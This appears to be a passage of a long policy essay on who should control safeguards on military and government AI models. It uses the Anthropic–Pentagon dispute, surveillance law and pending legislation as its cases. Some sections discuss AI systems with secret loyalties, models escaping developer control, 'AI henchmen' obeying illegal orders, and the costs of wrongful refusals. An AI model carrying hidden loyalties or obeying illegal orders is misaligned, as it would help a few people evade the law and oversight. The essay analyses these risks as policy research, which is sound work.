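In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026), chief legal affairs officer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), adds an argument about fairness. AFPI is the think tank that supported the government in the Washington case. She argues that a company that sells to the military and promotes itself as indispensable takes on responsibilities, and cannot then decide when the country may use the company's technology to defend itself.

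This argument is less convincing because Anthropic's two prohibitions were there from the start, before the Pentagon came to depend on Claude. The Pentagon, not Anthropic, wanted to change the agreement. A new administration may reasonably want different terms from those its predecessor accepted, but that is a reason to renegotiate or buy elsewhere.

The premise about predictability supports less than AFPI claims. O'Neill groups "uncertainty, conditionality, and private veto claims" as supply chain concerns, but a fixed condition need not be uncertain. Planners can read a ban on autonomous targeting before they design anything around the model. They have much more trouble with a vague term, or with a new version that refuses tasks the old one performed. Clear definitions and testing would help with both, and an unrestricted model would need testing just as much.

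Accountability is the more important premise, and it depends on voters finding out what officials do. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in the Washington case with the two civil liberties groups' brief, describes how the government has interpreted surveillance law in secret. One statute let it demand business records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations. Officials secretly decided that this covered essentially all domestic phone records, and the National Security Agency collected them for nearly a decade. After the attacks of September 2001, Justice Department lawyers also secretly approved a warrantless wiretapping programme, and the public did not see their reasoning for years. People who sue over such programmes often cannot prove they were watched, or find that the government claims the evidence is a state secret.

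In practice, an "all lawful uses" clause can therefore allow every use that the executive branch's own lawyers approve. The Pentagon analyst with two hundred names would probably get their approval. According to the ACLU and CDT, a 2016 Pentagon manual lets staff intentionally collect publicly available information about Americans if they reasonably believe a department function requires it. The manual counts anything the public can buy as publicly available. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of a person's phone location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers that decision narrow and says it does not address purchases. On that view, the agency could buy location records for all two hundred people without a warrant.

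The government's supporters can reply that Anthropic's chief executive is even less accountable than a Justice Department lawyer, and that some members of Congress can examine secret programmes. This is a good argument against giving companies the final say, but it does not justify making the executive branch's reading of the law the only limit. A group of human rights organisations argued in a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026) that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon may define for itself the lawful use of AI in targeting.

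### Developer control

Anthropic argues that a developer should set the limits on its model because it knows how the model fails, and safe use depends on that knowledge. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told the California court that the usage policy reflects the company's technical expertise, experience and "values as a company". A brief by the free speech group FIRE and several other organisations (2026) quotes his declaration.

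Expertise can justify only some of that policy, and even there it may be a better argument for giving the developer a duty to warn than a right to decide. The maker of a jet engine knows the temperature at which the blades fail, but an air force decides whether a mission justifies exceeding it. Anthropic could answer that pilots accept the risk of engine failure, while civilians near a target have not accepted the risk of model failure. This is a good reason for someone besides the commander to have a say, but that person does not have to work for the developer.

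The argument from the right to refuse is that people may generally decline to take part in what they think is wrong, and a company may decline a sale. This doesn't depend on the developer knowing more than the customer. FIRE and its partners also argue that safeguards are a form of expression. They cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated online platforms' editorial choices as protected speech, and conclude that the government cannot force a company to run a model without safeguards, just as it cannot force a newspaper to print an article.

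The comparison works better for a public chatbot than for military software. If Claude ranks targets on a closed network, nobody will mistake the list for Anthropic's opinion. But a company can decline a sale without arguing that its model's output is speech, unless a statute such as the Defense Production Act compels it to supply. FIRE accepts that the Pentagon generally has leeway in choosing its contractors, provided it does not use that choice to punish speech.

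Civil liberties groups make a third argument, about abuse of power. A government that wants to watch its population needs suppliers, and each one that refuses can make a surveillance programme slower, more expensive or more public. Where the law has gaps, a company's refusal may be the only obstacle. The ACLU and CDT therefore think Anthropic was right to insist on its surveillance limit and to talk about it publicly.

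However, a company that acts as a check chooses which abuses to resist. The two groups cite a *New York Times* report suggesting that Anthropic had not objected to the use of its models on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That information can include Americans' messages with foreign targets, and warrantless searches of those messages are among the practices the groups most dislike. Anthropic's red line covers fewer practices than theirs, and they cannot make the company extend it.

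A developer may also be unable to tell that it is contributing to surveillance. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed by Hendrix, asked what Anthropic would do if its model turned out to run most of the country's licence plate readers or most of its large data brokers. A broker could use Claude to compile profiles and sell them to an agency that has never had a Claude account. Duffy praised companies that refuse to be paid for mass surveillance, but said they should also push for much stronger privacy laws.

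### Refusing to sell and directing operations

The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Thayer, writing for AFPI, accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may choose another vendor. They disagree about sales with conditions. AFPI regards a condition on lawful use as a way of directing operations, whereas Anthropic regards it as a partial refusal to sell.

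| Vendor's decision | Example | When the military learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Declines a project | Google leaves the drone swarm competition | Before it depends on the vendor |
| Sells with fixed prohibitions | Anthropic's two red lines | When it agrees to the terms |
| Considers exceptions one mission at a time | The phone call that Emil Michael described | During the operation |
| Cuts off a service in use | Starlink near Kherson, if Reuters is right | After troops depend on it |

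A fixed prohibition is much closer to declining a project than to cutting off troops in a battle, for two reasons. The military learns of the limit before it commits, so it can plan around it. The vendor also decides about a kind of use rather than a particular mission. A company that will not supply autonomous weapons of any kind does not need to know where the army is fighting, while a company that grants exceptions by phone has to judge each operation.

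O'Neill's best reply is that these differences fade once a product is part of military systems. A vendor can then influence operations without mentioning them, by threatening to withhold its next model. A dependable supplier does acquire this kind of leverage, but the military can foresee it when it reads the contract and can limit it by keeping a second supplier ready.

That remedy requires a second supplier. Until February 2026 Claude was the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems, so if Anthropic refused a use there, the Pentagon had no approved alternative. A sole supplier's refusal has much the same effect as a government policy, even though the company has only declined to sell. The distinction between refusing and directing is still accurate in that case, but it is little help in judging how much power the company has.

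A single company's refusal matters less when there are many suppliers. Suppose eight companies each have an even chance of refusing a surveillance project and decide independently. All eight would refuse about once in 256 cases. Anthropic's refusal would then do little to constrain the military, which answers AFPI, but it would also do little to protect anyone from surveillance, which undermines the argument from abuse. Refusals can protect the public only when suppliers are scarce or act together, and the complaint about private vetoes is strongest under those same conditions.

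Real companies do not decide independently. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google urged their employers to support Anthropic, while fear of being designated a supply chain risk discourages companies from doing so. For a true monopoly, the law has long been able to require the supplier to serve everyone on reasonable terms, as it often does with electricity companies. Congress could impose such a duty on a dominant AI developer and list the uses it may still refuse. This would be much fairer than letting the customer decide mid-negotiation that the supplier is a security threat.

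### Control by legislation

The argument for legislation is that the other limits don't last. A contract binds only while both sides want it, and an agency can rewrite its own policy. For example, OpenAI's contract cites the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. A statute would bind future defense secretaries and vendors until Congress changed it.

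Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, told Hendrix that Congress should decide how much human judgment the use of force requires. He pointed out that the Pentagon has never banned fully autonomous weapons and has only set up a process for senior leaders to review them. The accountability argument also supports leaving the decision to Congress, because its members are elected too and the Constitution gives them the power to make rules for the armed forces.

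Congress included a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Toh said that if the Pentagon waives its own safeguards for such weapons, it must tell Congress and give its reasons, which he called the "bare minimum".

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in June 2026, in its draft of the act for fiscal year 2027. The draft would require that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system record the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but it could still help choose nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit that use.

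Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. That would seem to stop the analyst if the two hundred people were in the country. The ban would protect a foreign student in Ohio but not an American living in Paris, whereas OpenAI's contract language protects Americans wherever they are. But Liang finds the draft less specific about domestic surveillance than rival bills from other Democratic senators, so the analyst's lawyers might find an exception.

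The House version would require the Pentagon to update its directive and leave it far more discretion than the Senate version. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. A motion to begin debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier, and by mid-November staff from the two committees were negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind most of the Senate's AI provisions, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee, so those provisions would probably return.

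Whether legislated guardrails on AI pass depends partly on matters unrelated to AI. *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, lists the "first-ever guardrails" on the Pentagon's use of AI among her achievements in the bill. But she voted against the bill because of its $1.15 trillion budget and because it did not address the war in Iran.

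Other proposals concern the release of powerful models to the public, and they differ sharply over who could stop one.

| Proposal | Main effect on control | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill | Congress bans some military uses | Approved in committee; no vote by the full Senate |
| House defence bill | Pentagon updates its own rules | Passed by the House |
| FRONTIER Act | More incident reporting; audits when AI helps build new models | Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it |
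| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department can ask a judge to halt a model | Shared privately with members of Congress |
| National AI Charter Act | Federal approval before release of high-risk systems | Published as a framework, not introduced |

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the changes to the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan may advance without her Republican co-author. They also report that three House members from both parties have released an outline of another safety bill. Under Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter proposal, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter approved by Congress and renewed every ten years to operate.

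Anthropic would make it much harder for the government to intervene. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act under the company's draft, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

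The Commerce Department stopped Claude Fable 5 with a letter. Under Anthropic's proposed bill, it would have needed a court order, and it probably would not have got one if, as Anthropic claims, weaker models could find the same flaws. Requiring a judge's approval is a good protection against arbitrary orders. But the bill sets a high threshold, and a model that helped criminals shut down one hospital after another might never meet it if each case were judged separately. Anthropic is also one of the companies the bill would regulate.

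Legislation has two weaknesses. Congress is slow, and Duffy complained of "complete congressional inaction" on privacy. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for AI laws, with their scope and timing uncertain because government is divided. A statute can also fail after it passes if its wording is stretched, as happened with the word "relevant", and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" could be stretched just as easily. The Senate draft's detailed requirements would help prevent this, but the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

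### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Supporters of independent control argue that developers and governments both have conflicts of interest. A developer profits from releasing its model, a government may want to use the model in ways the public would reject, and each has reasons to overstate how well its own safeguards work. Supporters conclude that someone else should examine those safeguards. Of the four powers over safeguards, this mostly means sharing the power to observe, since auditors don't usually set safeguards or switch them off.

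The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is the broadest American commitment of this kind. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Signing was voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that President Trump would name someone to oversee the accord, so it is more independent of the companies than of the government.

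Earlier that month, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An auditor who visits once a year sees what the company has prepared, while an embedded evaluator could notice day-to-day changes, such as engineers loosening a classifier to fix a customer's complaint. But evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, and the company can end the arrangement if it dislikes their findings.

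A law can make outside review harder for developers to avoid. Illinois has adopted an audit law for developers of the most powerful models, and Anthropic's draft bill would require regular reviews by evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent risk covered by the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. That report could start the process of halting a model, which would give outside evaluators real influence. Much would depend on who paid them and whether a developer could replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one.

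Federal law could also undo what states have done. Anthropic's bill would override some state rules on outside evaluation. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June, would override state laws more broadly. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks this provision makes it harmful on balance. That seems right if the federal requirements turn out weaker than a state's, since the state would then lose audits it already had.

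None of these arrangements clearly covers a closed government network. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic could test whether Claude Gov refuses to profile two hundred Americans, but would not see the analyst's request. Monitoring the government's use of the model requires people who have government clearance and can report outside the chain of command. Inspectors general and congressional committees already have much of the necessary access, so giving them technical staff may achieve more than adding another private auditor.

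### Safeguards that no leader can remove alone

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives a reason not to trust either a company or a government with sole control. Seizing power illegally has usually required many people's help, so soldiers or officials can stop an attempt by refusing to take part. A leader with capable AI systems might need far fewer people. The study describes systems that openly obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties that a developer has trained into them, and a small group's exclusive access to the most powerful models. Either a head of state or a company's chief executive could exploit these.

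The recommendations combine several of the approaches above. Developers should train models not to help with a coup and let outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person should command enough of it to seize power. A Pentagon with eight vendors meets part of these recommendations, but having several suppliers does little to help if all eight have promised to adjust their filters on request.

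*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, argues that developers should design AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to refuse to break important laws, even when the person in charge orders them to. It calls an agent that would break the law out of loyalty an "AI henchman". The danger is greatest in government, where a human official can refuse an illegal order and may go to prison for obeying it. Replacing officials with agents that obey such orders would remove that check without anyone voting to abolish it.

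A law-following model should be easier for the Pentagon to accept than Anthropic's red lines, because it would add no restrictions beyond the law. But it would not satisfy Anthropic on surveillance, because it would analyse any location records the Pentagon could lawfully buy.

Someone also has to tell the model what the law is. If it defers to the executive branch's lawyers, a secret memorandum like the one that approved warrantless wiretapping would be enough to get its help. If it relies on its own reading, the developer shapes that reading through training. A workable compromise might be for the model to follow published statutes and court decisions, and to require a judge's order before it helps with the few most dangerous kinds of request, such as using troops to stop Congress from meeting.

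Such a safeguard is useful only if neither the developer nor the president can remove it. One design would give separate digital keys to the developer, the agency and a body that answers to Congress or the courts, and the system would load a changed model only if two of the three approved. Anyone who controls the machines could install software that skips this check, so the independent body would also need some control over the hardware. The design cannot work for an open-weight model, because the agency can run another copy elsewhere.

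Constitutions already contain limits that a president cannot lift alone, and voters accept them because they do not depend on trusting whoever holds office. Refusals trained into a model can be defended the same way, though an elected president might call them the worst kind of veto. This defense works only if legislators choose the refusals, so it would not justify a developer secretly training its own list into a military model. A statute would also protect developers, because under the D.C. Circuit's ruling a company that trains in such a refusal on its own initiative may be manipulating its product.

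### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence would settle some of these disputes. Testers can measure whether a model identifies targets reliably, and the Pentagon can count how often vendors' limits interfere with real work. Other disputes are about unsettled law. Anthropic and the ACLU worry that current law allows mass analysis of purchased data, while Toh thinks such analysis conflicts with the Fourth Amendment. Neither the Supreme Court nor Congress has directly addressed this question, which a court could decide without knowing more about AI.

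One way to identify a disagreement about values is to ask whether better technology would change anyone's mind. It might change Anthropic's mind about autonomous weapons, since Amodei objects mainly that current models make too many mistakes. The Catholic scholars who supported the company in court would still object. Zeale's *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists support AI company's suit against government* quotes their view that a just war requires human judgment, which rules out lethal autonomous weapons however accurate they become. The two objections support the same clause today but would lead to different ones if the models improved.

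Anthropic's objection about surveillance becomes stronger as the technology improves. A model that confuses people who share a name produces poor profiles, which become much more intrusive once it stops making that mistake. The remaining question is how much privacy people should give up for security.

The Pentagon's position also rests mainly on values. The Pentagon objected to a company having the authority to impose limits, so evidence that Anthropic's prohibitions had never obstructed a mission was unlikely to persuade it. Its amended contract with OpenAI suggests it was willing to restrict itself once a vendor conceded that the decision belonged to the government.

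## How trust in a government or agency changes the answer

During the negotiations over Claude, Emil Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon to use the model lawfully. Anthropic could have judged that request by the law that binds the agency, the people who oversee it, its record, whether outsiders can verify what it does, and whether anyone can undo its mistakes. Agencies differ so much on these points that whether "the government" should control the safeguards is too broad a question. The same tests apply to developers, and should be used to examine the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, which the California court thought was not enough to justify a designation.

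### A spy agency and a health agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks disease. Much of what is public about the NSA's conduct concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, with help from American companies, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages from Americans in contact with those targets.

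| Test | NSA, under Section 702 | CDC |
|---|---|---|
| Law | May target only foreigners abroad | Few powers over individuals, apart from quarantine |
| Overseers | Surveillance court, Justice Department, Congress | Congress, inspector general, outside scientists |
| Record | High targeting compliance; searches for Americans' messages in dispute | Mostly ordinary health work, with a grave exception at Tuskegee |
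| Verification | Most evidence is classified | Much of its data and advice is public |
| Undoing mistakes | People may never learn of them | Can correct advice, though some harm is permanent |

On paper, the NSA does well on the first two tests. According to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of PCLOB, a federal privacy watchdog, the surveillance court reviews the programme's procedures and each agency's compliance every year. The NSA's targeting complied with the rules at least 99.82% of the time from 2021 through 2024. The programme is also valuable, since NSA reporting from it appeared in 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief in 2025. But the watchdog is weaker than it should be, since its board lacked a quorum and so never voted on the report.

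A high targeting rate means that the NSA mostly targets the right people, but it doesn't measure how analysts later search for Americans' messages that the agency also collected. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, testified that agencies had repeatedly broken limits set by statute or the court, and that recent breaches included baseless searches for the messages of protesters, journalists and members of Congress.

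Many of the documented violations involve the FBI, which can search part of the same collection. The Justice Department's inspector general describes significant violations in 2020 and 2021, after the bureau had changed its systems to prevent them. Congress tightened the rules in 2024. FBI searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, according to PCLOB. ODNI's *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, puts compliance at 98.9%.

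These figures are weaker grounds for trust because they don't cover every search. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) explains that in August 2024, government overseers discovered that the FBI had a filtering tool that let staff find Americans' messages without recording or counting the searches. The government shut the tool down in early 2025. But press reports about a secret surveillance court opinion of 17 March 2026 say that the FBI had been using another such tool, and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. The 98.9% rate covers only searches that the FBI identified, so it may leave out the ones that most need checking.

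The court ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters but authorised another year of surveillance, according to press accounts collected in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing. Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator on the intelligence committee, told colleagues that the opinion describes "serious abuses". The committee's Republican chairman and Democratic vice chairman had asked for the opinion's release within 15 days, according to Office of Sen. Wyden's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate* (2026). The government also missed a legal deadline of 13 September and had still not published the opinion in late October. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the court found poor record-keeping or something much worse.

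Suppose an epidemiologist at the CDC gives a model the names of two hundred people who may have caught measles on a flight, and asks where each has been since and whom they have met. This is almost the same request the Pentagon analyst made. But a wrongful refusal could let the disease spread, and the CDC has few ways to use the answers against anyone. State health departments can also compare its findings with their own. It would be reasonable to let the CDC loosen a filter that blocks this work, under a rule against passing the profiles to the police or immigration officers. The NSA should have to persuade someone outside the agency before it can loosen the same filter. OpenAI's reported exclusion of the NSA from its Pentagon contract fits that approach.

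A health agency can still do terrible things. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis to study the disease, and the CDC was running the study when it ended. The researchers had openly published results in medical journals for decades, but the study continued until somebody outside the profession objected.

### "Lawful" depends on the law and on who reads it

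An "all lawful uses" clause is only as strict as the law and the lawyers who interpret it, and the law on purchased phone data is weak.

ACLU and CDT describe how the company X-Mode paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps. The code sent each phone's location to X-Mode, which sold the data to customers including the US military. The warrant rule in *Carpenter* concerned records demanded from a phone company, and the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts government demands on communications companies. The Act does not cover data brokers, which barely existed when Congress passed it.

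The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying such data for two and a half years. It kept the American records in a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from officials inside the agency. This was better than having no rule, but no judge reviewed the requests.

The government has legal arguments for buying these records from brokers. Advisers to the director of national intelligence suggested that a broker can consent to the sale on its own, and that intelligence work may be a "special need" to which the usual warrant rule does not apply. The Supreme Court has not rejected either theory. There is also a sensible practical argument that the American government shouldn't have to do without records that a foreign spy service or a shoe company can buy. The best answer is that the government, unlike a shoe company, can arrest people.

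An agency can also change its practice without a new law. FBI director Kash Patel told the Senate in March 2026 that the bureau buys commercially available information. The Washington Times (2026) understood him to mean location data, and reported that this reversed what his predecessor had told Congress in 2023. A statement quoted in FEDagent's *FBI Resumes Buying Commercial Data Renewing Debate Over Warrantless Surveillance* suggests that the FBI disputes this reading of Patel's remarks. Senator Ron Wyden called the purchases a Fourth Amendment violation, while Senator Tom Cotton defended them. In *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, Uren (2026) argues that the risk of the government abusing purchased data used to be theoretical and now feels more immediate.

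But pressure from Congress can also restrain an agency. The federal firearms agency dropped a phone-tracking contract after lawmakers objected, according to *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns*, from the office of Rep. Cloud. Members of both parties have also introduced a bill that would ban agencies from buying such data without a judge's order. If it passed, every "all lawful uses" clause would become stricter at once, without any developer negotiating. The clause is therefore a much better safeguard in a country that keeps its surveillance law up to date.

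Even a current statute needs someone to interpret it. In the dispute about filters, the court reportedly held that narrowing a set of results to one American's messages counts as searching for that person. The agencies had evidently not treated it that way. If a developer's model had done the narrowing, the developer would have been helping its customer do something the court considered unlawful, though the customer thought it was legal. Because the opinion is still secret, the developer might never have learned that the court disagreed.

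### When the administration changes

A model on a closed network stays there after the officials who bought it leave. If the current administration persuades a developer to remove refusals that would block an analyst's requests, and promises to use the model only on foreign targets, it may keep that promise. But the next administration inherits the same model, and if its lawyers read "lawful" differently, the developer can't restore the refusals.

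Section 702 shows that a surveillance authorisation can remain in force after legislators lose trust in the officials who hold it. In June the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. According to IBTimes UK, Democrats refused to support it while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting director of national intelligence. They were considering who would hold the power as well as the power itself. The law lapsed on 12 June, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force continue until they expire, which reportedly means March 2027. Two Republican committee chairmen also asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, authorising surveillance to fill the gap. If a president signed one, the executive branch would have helped to decide what its own "lawful uses" were.

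The surveillance court's approval lasts a year at most, after which the government must apply again. A developer and an agency that agree to loosen a safeguard could similarly have the exception expire six months after a new president takes office unless both renew it. The six months would give commanders time to prepare. On a government-run network, officials could ignore the expiry date, but they would then be in obvious breach of the agreement instead of relying on permission given to their predecessors.

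Voters may also have elected the new administration because it promised tougher surveillance. An expiry date would still let the government pursue that policy by asking Congress for a law or finding another vendor, but it would stop officials from adopting the policy quietly with a model that a developer had supplied for something else.

### Trust in the developer

At the appeals court hearing in May, Justice Department lawyer Sharon Swingle said the military feared that Claude might contain "red line" restrictions that the government did not know about. According to Bloomberg Government, Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its models without the military's permission. That reply doesn't address restrictions that were already in the model when it arrived.

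The "black box" argument applies to every vendor, because nobody can fully inspect any vendor's model, as the government more or less conceded in California. The government does have more reason to worry about a vendor that objects to its plans, because that vendor has a motive to conceal that its model will refuse some tasks. But a vendor eager for the sale has a motive to hide its model's weaknesses, and a commander may be worse off with a model that confidently picks the wrong building than with one that declines to pick any. The argument therefore supports testing every vendor's model thoroughly, with different tests for different motives.

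Developers do poorly on some of the other tests too. Few American laws restrict what refusals a company may train into a model, and its overseers are mostly its own directors and investors. Its policies can change as quickly as a government's. OpenAI once forbade military use and now supplies the Pentagon. But a developer's mistakes are often easier to undo, because a customer can keep an older version or switch to another vendor. This is harder when the developer updates classifiers while people are using the system, so the contract should let the customer return to the previous settings.

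Commercial motives make a developer harder to predict. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) quotes Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, supporting the June order against Claude Fable 5 by saying that some things matter more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation". Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public the month before. Investors might press a company to accept a large customer's terms, or to protect its reputation for caution. When the company refuses a contract, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is acting on principle or marketing itself.

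Selling to foreign customers can create another conflict. A developer that wants to keep selling in Europe may train its model to satisfy the European Commission, then build its Pentagon version from the same model. The Pentagon could reasonably ask which refusals were trained in response to another government's rules, and European governments could ask which were trained in response to Washington's.

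### Governments that depend on American companies

A foreign government that uses an American model has to trust the US government as well as the vendor. Anthropic received the June order to cut off foreign users of Fable at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). A Danish hospital regulator that had started using Fable that week would have lost access that night, whatever Anthropic had promised it.

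Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would spare Americans from the next suspension but could leave foreign governments worse off. American customers also lost Fable in June, so they had their own reasons to want it back. An order that affected only foreigners would have fewer critics in Washington and might last longer.

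For a foreign government, safeguards on the developer's servers can stop a corrupt police chief from misusing the model, but relying on those servers also lets the US government end the service. If the United States allowed the export, a copy on the foreign government's own machines would keep running, as Claude Gov does at the Pentagon, but the US government could still block new versions. An open-weight model that the foreign government has already downloaded avoids most of these risks, though it may be less capable. A cautious government might use the American model for work that could stop for a month and keep an open-weight model ready for its emergency services.

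People in those countries may disagree with their governments. Those whose police abuse surveillance tools might be glad that a foreign company can switch the tools off, even if the US government's reasons for a shutoff have nothing to do with them.

### When the preferred holder changes

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the better choice can change. Suppose an agency sends a model 100,000 requests a year, and M of them are misuse. Under government control, every request succeeds. Under developer control, the safeguards stop 80% of the misuse but wrongly refuse a share r of the lawful requests. Count the harm from each successful misuse as 100 and from each wrongful refusal as 1. The total harm is then:

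- 100M under government control;
- 20M + r(100,000 − M) under developer control.

| Misuses (M) | Wrongful refusal rate (r) | Harm, government control | Harm, developer control | Better holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 500 | about 1,100 | Government |
| 50 | 1% | 5,000 | about 2,000 | Developer |
| 50 | 10% | 5,000 | about 11,000 | Government |

With a wrongful refusal rate of 1%, developer control becomes better at about 12.5 misuses per 100,000 requests. At a rate of 10%, that threshold rises to about 125. A developer that wants to keep control of its safeguards therefore has a strong reason to reduce wrongful refusals. Cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower the threshold to just over one misuse per 100,000 requests.

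The two agencies differ in the harms as well as the rates. At a refusal rate of 1%, if secret surveillance by the NSA does ten times as much harm as the table assumes, developer control is better above about 1.25 misuses per 100,000 requests. If a wrongful refusal at the CDC does ten times as much harm as the table assumes, because it delays work on an outbreak, the threshold is about 125 per 100,000.

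The case for developer control also depends on the safeguards working. When lawful and unlawful requests look alike, a developer might stop only 10% of the misuse. With the original harms and a 1% refusal rate, the threshold would then be about 100 misuses. A developer that can't recognise a prohibited use has a weak claim to control it, however badly the agency behaves.

### Designing for the least trustworthy holder

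David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that people who design a constitution should assume every politician is a knave, even though many are not. On this view, safeguards should not be based on an agency's record, because the people who earned that record will leave. In a letter about Section 702, more than two dozen civil liberties groups similarly argued that "constitutional protections should not depend on who is president" (quoted in Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*).

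The calculation gives this objection some support. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an agency will misuse the model 5 times in 100,000 requests, and a 10% chance that new leaders will misuse it 500 times. The average is 54.5 misuses per 100,000 requests. With a wrongful refusal rate of 1%, the expected harm is 5,450 under government control and about 2,090 under developer control. Developer control is therefore better on average, even though there is a 90% chance that government control would turn out better.

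But Hume's assumption must also apply to developers, so the argument is against giving anyone sole control. Strict protections also have a drawback when officials are honest. PCLOB reports that the fall in FBI searches may partly reflect audit fatigue and fear of punishment for mistakes, which could cause agents to miss real threats.

Agencies can need different safeguards even if we plan for the worst person who might run each one. The worst possible director of the CDC could do great harm, but would have a much harder time spying on the president's opponents than the worst possible director of the NSA. The argument for planning around the worst leader is most convincing where misuse would be secret or permanent, and there even an agency with an excellent record should not be able to remove a safeguard alone. Where outsiders can see a mistake and the agency can correct it, a good record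 is a sensible reason to give the agency more control, as long as someone can take that control back if the record gets worse.
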